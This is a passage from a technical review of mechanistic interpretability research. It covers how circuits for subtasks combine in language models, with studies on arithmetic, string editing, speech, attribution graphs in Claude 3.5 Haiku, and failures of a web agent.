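Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and measured their circuits in Gemma-2-2b. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families. In one, both numbers had the same number of digits, and in another, their lengths differed by one digit. In a third the first number was longer, in a fourth the second number was longer, and in the last the second number had a single digit. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family, and separating them all took a much higher threshold.

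These families match differences in the model's behaviour. Swapping the two numbers in an addition problem sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even though the sum stays the same. An explanation of how the model adds a two-digit number to an eight-digit one might therefore not apply when the numbers are swapped.

*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024), an earlier study of the same model, found similar groups using only attention heads. When the two numbers had different lengths and both were longer than one digit, the model seemed to use heads from both the equal-length and single-digit circuits. This would be an example of a model combining known circuits on a harder problem. So far the only evidence is that the same heads ranked highly, and the results on overlap show that this is weak evidence.

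More stability isn't always better, so a researcher has to know which subtasks should share an algorithm before interpreting the measure. Adding parentheses to an expression such as "not True" doesn't change its value, so a model should treat both forms alike. But phi-1.5 used measurably different circuits for them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a change of circuit is appropriate.

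Sun also found that circuits became more stable when two larger models reasoned step by step about whether sports statements were plausible. Sun attributes this to the reasoning breaking the problem into simpler steps, which reuse the same components. The "subtasks" were random fifths of the dataset, so the experiment shows that importance scores varied less between samples of questions, but it doesn't directly test Sun's explanation.

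Stability, like most measures of overlap, scores each connection alone. Two connections that back each other up would each score near zero, as would two unused connections, so the measure can't show that a subtask depends on the pair. A low correlation also doesn't establish that the algorithms differ, as Makou and colleagues' copying circuits show, and Sun accepts that different circuits may implement the same procedure. To find out whether two subtasks use the same mechanism, researchers would have to ablate the same combinations of components on both and compare the joint losses.

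## Experiments on tasks built from known subtasks

Solving a composed task requires solving two or more subtasks that researchers chose in advance. Researchers can find a circuit for each subtask separately, then check whether these circuits account for what the model does on the whole task.

A model's success on subtasks can be a poor predictor of its success on the whole task. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested models on 18 tasks of the form $g(f(x))$, which apply one function and then another. One task is to find an English word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". Others are to add 10 to a number and double the result, or to remove a word's last letter and spell the rest backwards. Among the examples where a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters got every step right separately,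 it got the whole task wrong 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of examples on which it solved every step did not correlate with the share on which it also solved the whole task ($r^2 = 0.00$).

Larger models failed less often. On four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, failed 18% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may fail less often. But explaining each step separately can't account for these failures, because each step works in isolation.

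### Combining circuits by union

The simplest way to combine two circuits is to take their union, which keeps every component that belongs to either circuit and ablates the rest. This should work well if the model keeps its subtasks in separate parts, but early evidence for that was mixed. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for a subnetwork for each subtask in BERT, a language model, and ResNet-50, an image classifier, then ablated each subnetwork to see which abilities suffered. For some combinations of model and task, both subtasks seemed to have their own subnetworks. In another, detecting whether shapes touch had a small subnetwork of its own, while the subtask concerning the number of shapes was more spread out.

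In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested unions of circuits in a 58-million-parameter model they trained to edit strings of symbols. Each prompt gives one or two strings and names one of ten operations, or several nested ones.

| Operation | Example | Share of activations in the circuit | Circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D → A B C D | 13% | 99% |
| Echo | A B C D → A B C D D | 15% | 93% |
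| Repeat | A B C D → A B C D A B C D | 20% | 86% |
| Reverse | A B C D → D C B A | 16% | 96% |
| Swap | A B C D → D B C A | 16% | 94% |
| Shift | A B C D → B C D A | 16% | 95% |
| Append | A B, C D → A B C D | 34% | 75% |
| Prepend | A B, C D → C D A B | 39% | 73% |
| Remove first | A B, C D → C D | 28% | 97% |
| Remove second | A B, C D → A B | 16% | 92% |

To find a circuit, Mondorf and colleagues gave every activation $z_i$ in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks a gate $m_i$ between 0 and 1. The gate mixes the activation with its average over the operation's dataset, so the later layers receive $m_i z_i + (1 - m_i)\bar{z}_i$. They then trained the gates to minimise

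$$L(\text{model}, \text{circuit}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(\beta s_i)$$

The first term measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the model's, and the second penalises large circuits. The function $\sigma$ turns each trained number $s_i$ into a value between 0 and 1. During training, $\beta$ increases and pushes each gate towards 0 (ablated) or 1 (kept). On four compiled programs with known circuits, this method recovered exactly the right neurons.

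Some circuits also worked on other operations, but the reverse was often not true. The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy, while the copy circuit never repeated a string correctly, although repeating is copying twice. Averages over whole strings can hide such failures. When the task was to swap the first and last symbols, the copy circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.64 over all positions but only 0.01 where the correct output differs from a copy.

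The table gives accuracies for five unions. For the gain on another task, the starting figure is the better of the two separate circuits.

| Union | Task of the first circuit | Task of the second circuit | A gain on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Repeat, 86% → 69% | Reverse, 96% → 10% | Echo, 6% → 78% |
| Swap and reverse | Swap, 94% → 60% | Reverse, 96% → 45% | Shift, 7% → 33% |
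| Swap and repeat | Swap, 94% → 84% | Repeat, 86% → 0% | Reverse, 27% → 56% |
| Shift and echo | Shift, 95% → 56% | Echo, 93% → 46% | Copy, 83% → 94% |
| Reverse and echo | Reverse, 96% → 80% | Echo, 93% → 6% | Shift, 0% → 15% |

Mondorf and colleagues emphasise the gains, which they take as a sign of some modularity in the network. The jump on the echo task is striking, but echoing the last symbol isn't a combination of repeating and reversing. The full model could already echo almost perfectly, so the union may have kept enough of the parts needed for echoing. Mondorf and colleagues themselves suggest that adding the second circuit moves the activations towards those of some other task the model can do.

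The losses are more direct evidence about whether circuits can be combined. Every union became worse at both of its original tasks, losing 10 to 39 points on the first circuit's task and 47 to 87 on the second's. The larger loss on the second task probably comes from the ablation. Mondorf and colleagues set each activation outside the union to its average on the first circuit's task. Every prompt in that dataset contains the same instruction, so the averages may carry it too. If so, when the reverse circuit is added to the repeat circuit, for example, it runs in a network whose other activations still indicate "repeat".

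On the first circuit's task, adding the second circuit only returned more activations to their normal values. The averages stayed the same, so wrong averages can't explain the losses on that task. The full model, with all its activations at their normal values, performs these operations with 94% to 100% accuracy, so the remaining activations must offset the disturbance. This is an interaction, because the effect of adding the second circuit depends on whether the remaining activations also have their normal values.

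None of these tests used a task that combines the two operations, such as repeating a string and then reversing it. Mondorf and colleagues trained the model on nested instructions like this but scored the unions only on datasets with a single operation.

### Merging 39 circuits in a speech model

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) used combined circuits for a task that no single circuit could do. They started with HuBERT, a transformer trained on speech, and recordings of 20 English speakers pronouncing syllables of one consonant and one vowel. For each of 24 consonants and 15 vowels, they found a circuit that detects whether the sound is present.

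Plain unions of two vowel circuits worked much worse than running the circuits separately. Wei and colleagues give two reasons. Some circuits keep 2–3% of a weight matrix and others keep 15–20%, so the union behaves mostly like the denser circuit. Circuits can also interfere with each other, because a weight or connection that one needs may harm the other.

To correct for density, they multiply each circuit's contribution to a matrix by the geometric mean of the circuits' densities divided by that circuit's own density. With densities of 2% and 18%, the geometric mean is 6%, so they multiply the sparse circuit by 3 and the dense one by 1/3. To limit interference, they merge the circuits one matrix at a time, and merge a matrix only if every circuit's F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, stays within 0.02 of its unmerged value. Otherwise the circuits keep separate versions of that matrix.

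The order of merging also matters. With all 15 vowels, the unmerged circuits identified the right vowel 82.3% of the time. Merging the circuits one after another reduced this to 77.9%, but merging them in pairs, then merging the pairs, and so on, reduced it only to 81.8%. Merging in pairs produces a tree that records which circuits already share a matrix, so a later conflict with a third circuit doesn't undo that sharing.

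To transcribe a syllable, the system uses a separate circuit to determine whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The merged consonant and vowel modules then each identify one sound. This system got 64.8% of syllables right, compared with 66.0% when all 39 circuits stayed separate. At least two sounds shared each of 99.5% of the matrices, but only 30.3% were shared by all the sounds in a module.

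So circuits found separately can be useful parts of a larger system, and merging them lowered the score by only 1.2 points. But syllables are an easy case, because identifying the vowel doesn't require knowing the consonant, and neither module uses the other's output. Wei and colleagues also supplied the overall structure, with a gate to determine the order and a slot for each sound. Their procedure rejects any merge that does noticeable damage and keeps those parts separate, so a good final score doesn't show that the circuits interact little in HuBERT. The 66.0% baseline uses the same structure, so the comparison measures how much merging lowers the score, not how well the system explains how HuBERT processes syllables.

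### The subtasks people name and the steps models take

Wei and colleagues could choose the steps because they were building a system, whereas researchers explaining an existing model have to discover its steps. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano examined a step that seems unavoidable in arithmetic. To calculate 6 + 2 * 5, a person first notices that the multiplication comes before the addition. The researchers tested five models with up to 8 billion parameters on two tasks, finding the value of an expression and identifying only the first term to calculate, which in this example is "2 * 5".

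Neither the calculation circuit nor the circuit for choosing the first term fully explained the other's task. If the calculation circuit contained a circuit for choosing the first term, it should have transferred well to that task. When Kisako and colleagues grouped circuits by how well they worked on all the tasks, the circuit for choosing the first term wasn't consistently grouped with either the arithmetic or the language circuits. The researchers suggest that models may have no fixed circuit for this step, and may instead compute several terms at once or rely on learned shortcuts.

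That is plausible, but the circuits differ partly because the tasks have different outputs. One task requires the model to name a term from the prompt, and the score depends only on the first token of the answer ("2"). When calculating, a model could determine the order of operations without using the components that report it. A causal test would change which term the model internally selects to compute first and check whether the answer changes from 16 to 40, the result of adding first.

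Kisako and colleagues found that calculations written in numerals and in number words had similar circuits. Spelling out an expression and calculating it had different circuits even though the input was the same, so the required ability mattered more than the form of the input. They also compared choosing the first term in an expression with finding the head word of the lowest phrase in a sentence, since both involve nested structure. Neither circuit worked well on the other task. Some apparent transfer depends on circuit size. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out expressions also handled calculation reasonably well when it contained 2.5% of all connections, probably because spelling needs fewer connections and the extra ones helped with calculation.

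Of the tasks in these experiments, word problems are the most similar to the baker's problem. Their circuits transferred to other tasks in a pattern between the one for calculation and the one for converting expressions to and from words, as one might expect if a word problem combines calculation with reading. But the models had to answer immediately, and they were right only 11.4% to 36.8% of the time. So the circuits mostly reflect what models do on problems they get wrong, which might be little more than picking a number from the text.

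Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate result in examples where the model got both the steps and the whole task right. At each layer, they used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream directly into scores for words. When the task was to give the Spanish translation of an English word's opposite, the English opposite became prominent before the Spanish word did. In other tasks, including one with two steps of factual recall, no intermediate result appeared. In tasks that required adding a number and then doubling the result, the evidence of an intermediate value depended on whether the number added was 10 or 100.

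In 82% of the examples, the model showed either a strong sign of an intermediate result or almost none. It tended to skip the intermediate result when adding one fixed vector to the input's representation came close to the answer's representation. This property explained 65% of the variation between tasks. Accuracy explained much less, so the model doesn't skip the intermediate result simply because it is failing at the task. The logit lens can miss results that the model stores in another form, but a second decoding method and interventions on the activations supported the same distinction.

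Circuits for finding opposites and for translating into Spanish might therefore explain the first task. But if the model solves a task directly, an explanation that combines circuits in this way would describe steps that don't occur.

Training can decide which method a model uses. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers to compute

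$$y = b^{(a^x)} \bmod 59$$

where "mod 59" means the remainder after division by 59. With $a = 2$, $b = 6$ and $x = 3$, the inner step gives $2^3 = 8$, and $6^8$ leaves a remainder of 4. The model never sees $a$ or $b$ directly and has to infer them from 24 examples in the prompt. In one training condition, the prompts began with examples of the subtask $a^x$, continued with examples of $b^x$, and ended with the composed task. In the other, each prompt contained only one kind of task. Both conditions used the same individual examples with the same overall weight in training.

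Both kinds of model learned the composed task with high accuracy but represented it differently. In models whose prompts began with the subtasks, Lee and colleagues could use a linear classifier to read the intermediate value and $b$ from the activations in middle layers. They could not do so reliably in the other models. They also gave the models subtask examples with one pair of values for $a$ and $b$, followed by composed examples with another pair. Models trained on ten examples of each subtask and four of the composed task failed completely, as expected if they were relying on the subtask examples.

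Models trained on four examples of each subtask and 16 of the composed task seemed to mix the two methods. The intermediate values were easy to read at the first composed example, when the models had seen only subtask examples, but became much harder to read after that. On the mismatched prompts, these models improved slightly as they saw more composed examples. The amount of subtask information varied gradually across training conditions, so the models weren't simply using one method or the other.

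These results come from linear classifiers and model performance, and Lee and colleagues did not patch the intermediate value to check that the models used it. Still, the results suggest that a composed task may not have a single mechanism even within one model, because the mechanism can change from one example in the prompt to the next.

### How the task changes what a head does

Explaining subtasks separately is easiest if each component keeps the same role wherever it appears. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested whether components do so by keeping the facts in a prompt fixed and changing only the question. Each prompt states whether each of three connections, A→B, B→C and A→C, is present. One question asks whether there is a path from A to C through B, which requires both A→B and B→C. Another asks whether the direct connection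 A→C is present.

In each of five models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they chose three attention heads at increasing depth and a later point in the residual stream. They measured the influence of one site $i$ on a later site $j$ by pushing the output of $i$ a distance $\delta$ in each direction and comparing the results:

$$\text{influence}_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

Here $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the activations at $j$ after the two pushes, measured along a direction that distinguishes the two questions. The rest of the network runs normally, so the influence includes effects that pass through other components. The figures below are for the earliest of the three heads in Falcon-H1-1.5B.

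| Influence of the first head on | Path question | Direct-connection question |
|---|---|---|
| Second head | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| Third head | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

Changing the question more than doubled the first head's influence on the third and nearly removed its influence on the second. The pattern of influence also changed in the other four models.

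Mohapatra and Bassett compared these changes with changes in importance, which is how much the logit difference drops when a site is mean-ablated. They treated each pattern of influence or importance as a vector. In the four models they compared, the direction of the influence vector changed by 0.8 to 30 degrees more than that of the importance vector. This comparison is weak because the residual stream accounted for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance vectors. With only the three heads included, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two.

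#### Switching the task inside the model

Different wording could affect a head for reasons unrelated to the task. To rule this out, Mohapatra and Bassett kept the whole prompt fixed and changed the model's internal activations. They used Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, and two simpler questions: whether fact 1 (A→B) is present, and whether fact 2 (B→C) is present. They averaged the early activations for each question, took the difference between the two averages, and added it to the activations for a prompt with the fact 1 question.

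Both models then answered as if the question had been about fact 2. Applied in both directions, the edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers and preserved it on all 512 where the answers were the same. Random edits changed no answers.

After the edit, the same heads responded to a different fact. Mohapatra and Bassett measured how much each head's output changed when they changed each of the three facts, then calculated each fact's share of the total response. The share for fact 2 rose by 79 percentage points in Gemma's second head and 97 in its third. The increases in Qwen were 69 and 92 points. The pattern of influence between sites also became much closer to the normal pattern for the fact 2 question. The squared distance between the two patterns fell by 93% in Gemma and 77% in Qwen.

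No single head was responsible for the change of answer. Restoring either head to its original output while leaving the edit in place reversed less than 2% of the edit's effect. An explanation of the change would have to include many components, most of which do the same general job for a different fact.

#### Predicting one head from another

If an earlier head's effect on a later one depends on the task, a description made for one task should make worse predictions on another. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this with response maps. They pushed the second head's output back and forth along two directions. For direction $k$, let $u_k$ be the resulting difference in that head's output and $v_k$ the difference in the third head's output. Each direction gives a matrix $M_k$, and the response map $M$ is the average of the two:

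$$M = \frac{M_1 + M_2}{2}, \qquad M_k = \frac{v_k u_k^{\top}}{u_k \cdot u_k}$$

Multiplying the map $M$ by any new change in the second head's output gives a predicted change in the third head's output. For each prompt, they calculated one map before the task edit and another after it.

For the test, they replaced the second head's output with its output from a run where one fact was different. They then predicted the change in the third head, using either the map for the current task state or the average of the two maps. Suppose, for simplicity, that a change of 1 in the second head changes the third by 0.8 before the edit and by 0.2 after it. The average map predicts 0.5 in both cases, so it is always off by 0.3, while the map for the current state can be exactly right.

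Using the matching map reduced the mean squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. A fixed description of how one head affects the other would therefore be much less accurate than a task-specific one in Gemma, but nearly as accurate in Qwen. So this effect may not depend strongly on the task in every model, even though the task edit redirected the heads in both. The researchers also tested the maps on the same prompts they used to make them, so they don't yet know whether a map made on one prompt works on another.

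A final experiment measured an interaction between two facts in versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on graph tasks. The models had to say whether two connections were both present. Mohapatra and Bassett added the same change to the second head in two prompts, to mimic adding the first connection. The second connection was present in only one of the prompts, so only there could adding the first change the answer. The mean squared response of the third head was 1.40 times as large in Gemma when the second connection was present, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. The third head therefore behaves like a partial AND gate, because it responds more when the second connection is present but still responds when it is absent.

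Reading fact 1 and reading fact 2 are both subtasks of the path question, so these models would be good for testing whether the circuits for two subtasks explain the task composed of them. Mohapatra and Bassett compared the tasks but did not combine their circuits.

### Heads that look relevant but interfere

Researchers often identify an attention head's role from what it attends to. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied this approach to four multi-step tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about 1 billion parameters per token. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, ablated them, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

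The most important group of heads differed between models. For IOI, the ablation that reduced accuracy most was of previous token heads in Pythia (by 82 percentage points), S-inhibition heads in OLMo (32 points), and name movers in OLMoE (18 points). No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same most important group with an effect of similar size.

Despite these differences, the models may use the same algorithm, since backup heads can make one of its steps look less important than another. Xu also found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues had found on very similar prompts.

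In Pythia, two steps of the IOI task interacted strongly. Ablating the heads selected as name movers raised accuracy by 7 points, and ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33. Ablating both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with the 26 expected if the effects were additive. The average logit difference fell from +4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. The separate effects therefore add up to only about half of the joint loss in accuracy, although thresholds may account for some of the gap. Testing only the name movers would have suggested that they were useless or slightly harmful. This is one of the few measurements of an interaction between two subtasks rather than between copies of the same component.

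Xu also found heads that looked relevant but made performance worse. In the task about people and cities, ablating the five heads that attended most selectively to the right person's city raised Pythia's accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. These heads attended almost as much to the wrong city, and four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, as many heads do when nothing in the prompt matches the pattern they respond to. Xu suggests that their output was competing with the useful signal.

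Excluding heads of this type led Xu to another group of five, whose ablation lowered accuracy by 16 points. But the same exclusion rule failed in OLMo, where several of the excluded heads were needed for the task. Xu recommends ablating heads individually to distinguish those that help from those that interfere, and says that the effect of ablating a group is roughly the sum of the individual effects. In Pythia, the effects didn't add up this way. Ablating each of the five interfering heads alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, which sums to at least 65, but ablating all five together raised it by 37. Accuracy could have risen by at most 51 points, but that limit explains only part of the difference.

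As Xu acknowledges, this is the only clear case of interference among the 12 combinations, so it may be uncommon. Interference is still a problem for composed tasks, because a head that helps with one subtask may be active and harmful during another. A union of the two circuits would include that head without showing which role it plays.

### Which kinds of composition have survived testing

Circuits have combined well when the subtasks run side by side and a separate mechanism puts their answers together, as in the syllable transcriber. Even there, the researchers had to let the circuits keep separate parts wherever sharing caused problems. Simply taking the union of circuits has worked less well. The circuits interfered with one another in both the string-editing model and HuBERT, although Wei and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which the union of two GPT-2 circuits largely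 preserved both abilities.

Studies of tasks in which one subtask feeds another have looked at how models represent the steps. Some models compute the expected intermediate result and others don't. In the baker's problem, one subtask's output becomes the next one's input, components from several subtasks fail together, and the model first has to work out which subtasks it needs. None of these studies combined circuits found on separate subtasks to predict the model's answers under any of these conditions.

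## Case studies of large models and multi-step behaviour

In the composed-task experiments, researchers chose the subtasks, but those who study large models usually start from something the model already does and try to discover the steps.

### One subtask in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, an early case study by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from high school biology to professional accounting. Each question involves two subtasks, knowing which answer is right and giving its letter. The second is surprisingly hard for small models. Chinchilla gave the right letter 68% of the time, but a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did so only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. The smaller model reached 32% when the researchers scored the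 text of the answers instead, so it knew some answers that it couldn't match to a letter.

The researchers set aside the knowledge subtask and looked for the components that choose the letter, using six topics on which Chinchilla did well. They calculated how much each of its 5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks directly raised the correct letter's logit relative to the average for all four letters. Only 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. They then patched the outputs of all 45 from a question whose answer was, say, C into a run on a different question, and this was usually enough to make the model answer C. The standard tools therefore worked on a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small.

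Explaining what the heads compute was harder. The most interesting ones attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. A head finds that letter by comparing a query computed at the end of the prompt with a key computed at each letter. The researchers guessed that the queries and keys encode a place in a list, such as "third item". They compressed both to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions, and then changed the labels. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla also did badly on those questions. So the heads seem to rely partly on an item's place in the list and partly on something specific to the letters A to D.

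The researchers found largely the same components on artificial questions that require no knowledge, such as which option matches a given word. This suggests that the letter-choosing circuit works in much the same way however the model arrives at the answer, so it may be possible to explain the two subtasks separately. But they traced the circuit only a short way back from the output, and they didn't examine how it behaves when the model fails to recall the fact correctly.

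### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, published two papers on tracing several steps at once. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

The method starts by training a stand-in for the MLP blocks. This stand-in, a cross-layer transcoder, is a separate network that approximates the blocks' outputs using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

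$$a_k = \phi(E_k h'_k), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{MLP}}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

Here $h'_k$ is the stream that the MLP block in layer $k$ reads, $a_k$ holds the activations of that layer's features, $E_k$ and $D_{k \to \ell}$ are trained matrices, and $\phi$ sets weak activations to zero. The second formula replaces the MLP output of layer $\ell$ with the sum of what features in layer $\ell$ and earlier layers write there.

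When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer test model with the transcoder in place of its MLP blocks, its most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time. For each prompt they study, they therefore add error terms, which are the differences between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at their values from the original run. With the error terms included, the resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

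With attention and scaling frozen, the input to each feature is simply a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the tokens of the prompt. Each contribution is an edge in the graph. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all the frozen routes between the two. The full graph is enormous, so the researchers prune the nodes and edges that contribute little, often removing about nine-tenths of the nodes. They then group similar features by hand and label the groups. The edges are valid for one prompt only, because on another prompt the heads would attend to different places and different features would be active.

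The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. The researchers test them by suppressing or boosting a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The edges into a node add up exactly to its input only because of how the researchers build the graph. Suppose a feature becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and two earlier features contribute 0.8 each. The graph shows two equal edges that sum to 1.6. Removing either source leaves an input of 0.8, below the threshold, so the feature's activation falls from 1.6 to zero. The feature is an AND gate with an interaction of −1.6, but its edge weights are the same as they would be for an additive feature. Freezing the attention patterns also hides any interaction in which one feature changes where a head attends. Researchers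 can discover both kinds of dependence only in the later interventions on the original model, and only if they disable the right groups of features together.

### From Dallas to Austin, and a planned rhyme

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the attribution graph for this prompt, "Dallas" activates features related to Texas, while "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. Both groups feed into features that promote the word "Austin". Another path runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

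Lindsey and colleagues tested the intermediate step by suppressing the Texas features and adding California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Features for China produced "Beijing", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although some swaps required stronger activations. Each answer was the capital of the substituted place, which is good causal evidence that one subtask feeds another. It also suggests that the second step works the same way for many places.

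The finding may not extend to all two-step questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models compute an intermediate result for some two-step problems but solve others directly, with no detectable intermediate result. Because the model also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, it is unclear how much it depends on the two-step path and whether each path can compensate if the other fails.

The second example concerns planning. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features contributed to the final word and to earlier words leading up to it, such as "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model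 wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added features for "green", the line ended in "green". They repeated the experiment with 25 poems, replacing the planned word with a random one, and the line ended in the new word 70% of the time.

The choice of the word "like" depended partly on a subtask whose result appeared several tokens later. A researcher who studied only that word might have explained it by grammar alone. Explaining each word separately could therefore miss dependence between subtasks, even in a short line of verse.

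These case studies are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Some of the missing computation is in the error terms, which have no interpretation. The graphs also leave out features that are inactive because they were suppressed, and the transcoder may reach the same output as the MLP blocks by a different mechanism. The researchers found the method less useful on long prompts and long chains of internal reasoning, which is a serious limitation because complex tasks tend to have both.

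### Adding attention to the graphs

The original graphs show which earlier positions influenced a feature but not why the heads attended to them. In the Dallas example, the graphs can show that a head moved information about Texas to the end of the prompt, but not why it attended to the position holding that information. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published later in 2025 by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, addressed this gap.

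A head's attention to a position depends on a score, which is the dot product of a query and a key. Ignoring errors and rescaling, write the residual stream at the query's position as a sum of feature directions $f_i$ with activations $a_i$, and at the key's position as a sum of directions $g_j$ with activations $b_j$. The score is then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \,\left(f_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, g_j\right)$$

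where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that the head uses to compute queries and keys. Each term is the product of one feature at each position, and the researchers can list the pairs that matter most.

Each pair of features behaves like an AND gate, because removing either feature removes the pair's whole contribution to the attention score. The effects of removing each feature separately therefore don't sum to the effect of removing both. The formula for the score has no terms for three or more features, so pairs are enough to explain a single score exactly. Higher-order interactions arise later, when the head turns its scores into attention weights. These weights must sum to 1, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others.

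Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary application to multiple-choice questions, the task used in the Chinchilla study, where harmful content pulls Claude 3.5 Haiku away from the right answer ("harm pressure"). Pairs of query and key features raise or lower the heads' attention to particular options, and steering a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Someone listing the subtasks of a multiple-choice question would probably not have included deciding whether to refuse. A validated circuit for choosing letters could therefore fail on these questions because the refusal subtask was inactive in the data used to find the circuit.

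### Behaviour that spreads over many tokens

All of these methods explain how a model computes one token, or at most how a choice at one position affects a few later words. A language model computes each token in a separate pass through its layers, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes, and each pass can draw on the text so far and on activations from earlier positions. A researcher could make an attribution graph for every token, but would still have to work out which of the 500 graphs contained the important decisions.

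The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* introduced "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders, which find patterns over longer stretches of text by using a model's average activation over a whole conversation turn. Averaging makes lasting states easier to find, but it discards the order of events, which a researcher needs to trace how one step led to another.

Agents add a further difficulty because small errors accumulate over a long task. An agent is a model that acts in an environment, such as a web browser, and sees the result before it acts again. If it had an independent 95% chance of choosing each action correctly, it would get 20 actions in a row right only 36% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because a wrong click opens a different page and changes all the later decisions. An explanation that accounts for 95% of single actions has the same problem, since it has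 to hold at every step to account for the outcome.

### A web agent that invents page elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* is a rare attempt to apply these tools to an agent on live websites. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks such as finding a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of CarMax, a used-car dealer. At each step, the prompt contained a summary of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of actions the model had to choose from. In the CarMax example, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked a "Shop" link. The researchers counted any action outside the list as a hallucination. Across 300 episodes, 32.6% of the 2,071 actions were hallucinations.

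Most of these actions were sensible general strategies. The model often referred to elements with names like "Search", "Find" or "Explore", which many websites have but the current page did not. The logit lens showed these words becoming prominent in the later layers, and at layer 24 the top word was often Chinese for "search".

#### Searching for the responsible components

The researchers first changed components one at a time while the model was choosing valid actions, multiplying each MLP block's output by ten and adding random noise to each head. Most of these changes had little effect. Some produced invalid actions, but these were mostly meaningless strings of characters, quite unlike the plausible mistakes the model makes on its own. The invalid actions were also labelled "hallucination", but the changes had not reproduced the mechanism behind the model's own mistakes.

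They then tried to repair hallucinations by tripling the output of some heads and halving the output of some MLP blocks.

| Heads tripled | Layers with MLP blocks halved | Hallucinations fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in layer 22 | 22, 23, 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| All in layers 22 and 27 | 22, 23, 24 | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Ten with the largest measured effects | 13, 15, 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% |
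| The same ten | 22, 23, 24 | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Ten whose attention differed most between valid and hallucinated actions | 22, 23, 24 | 6.3% | 2.5% |

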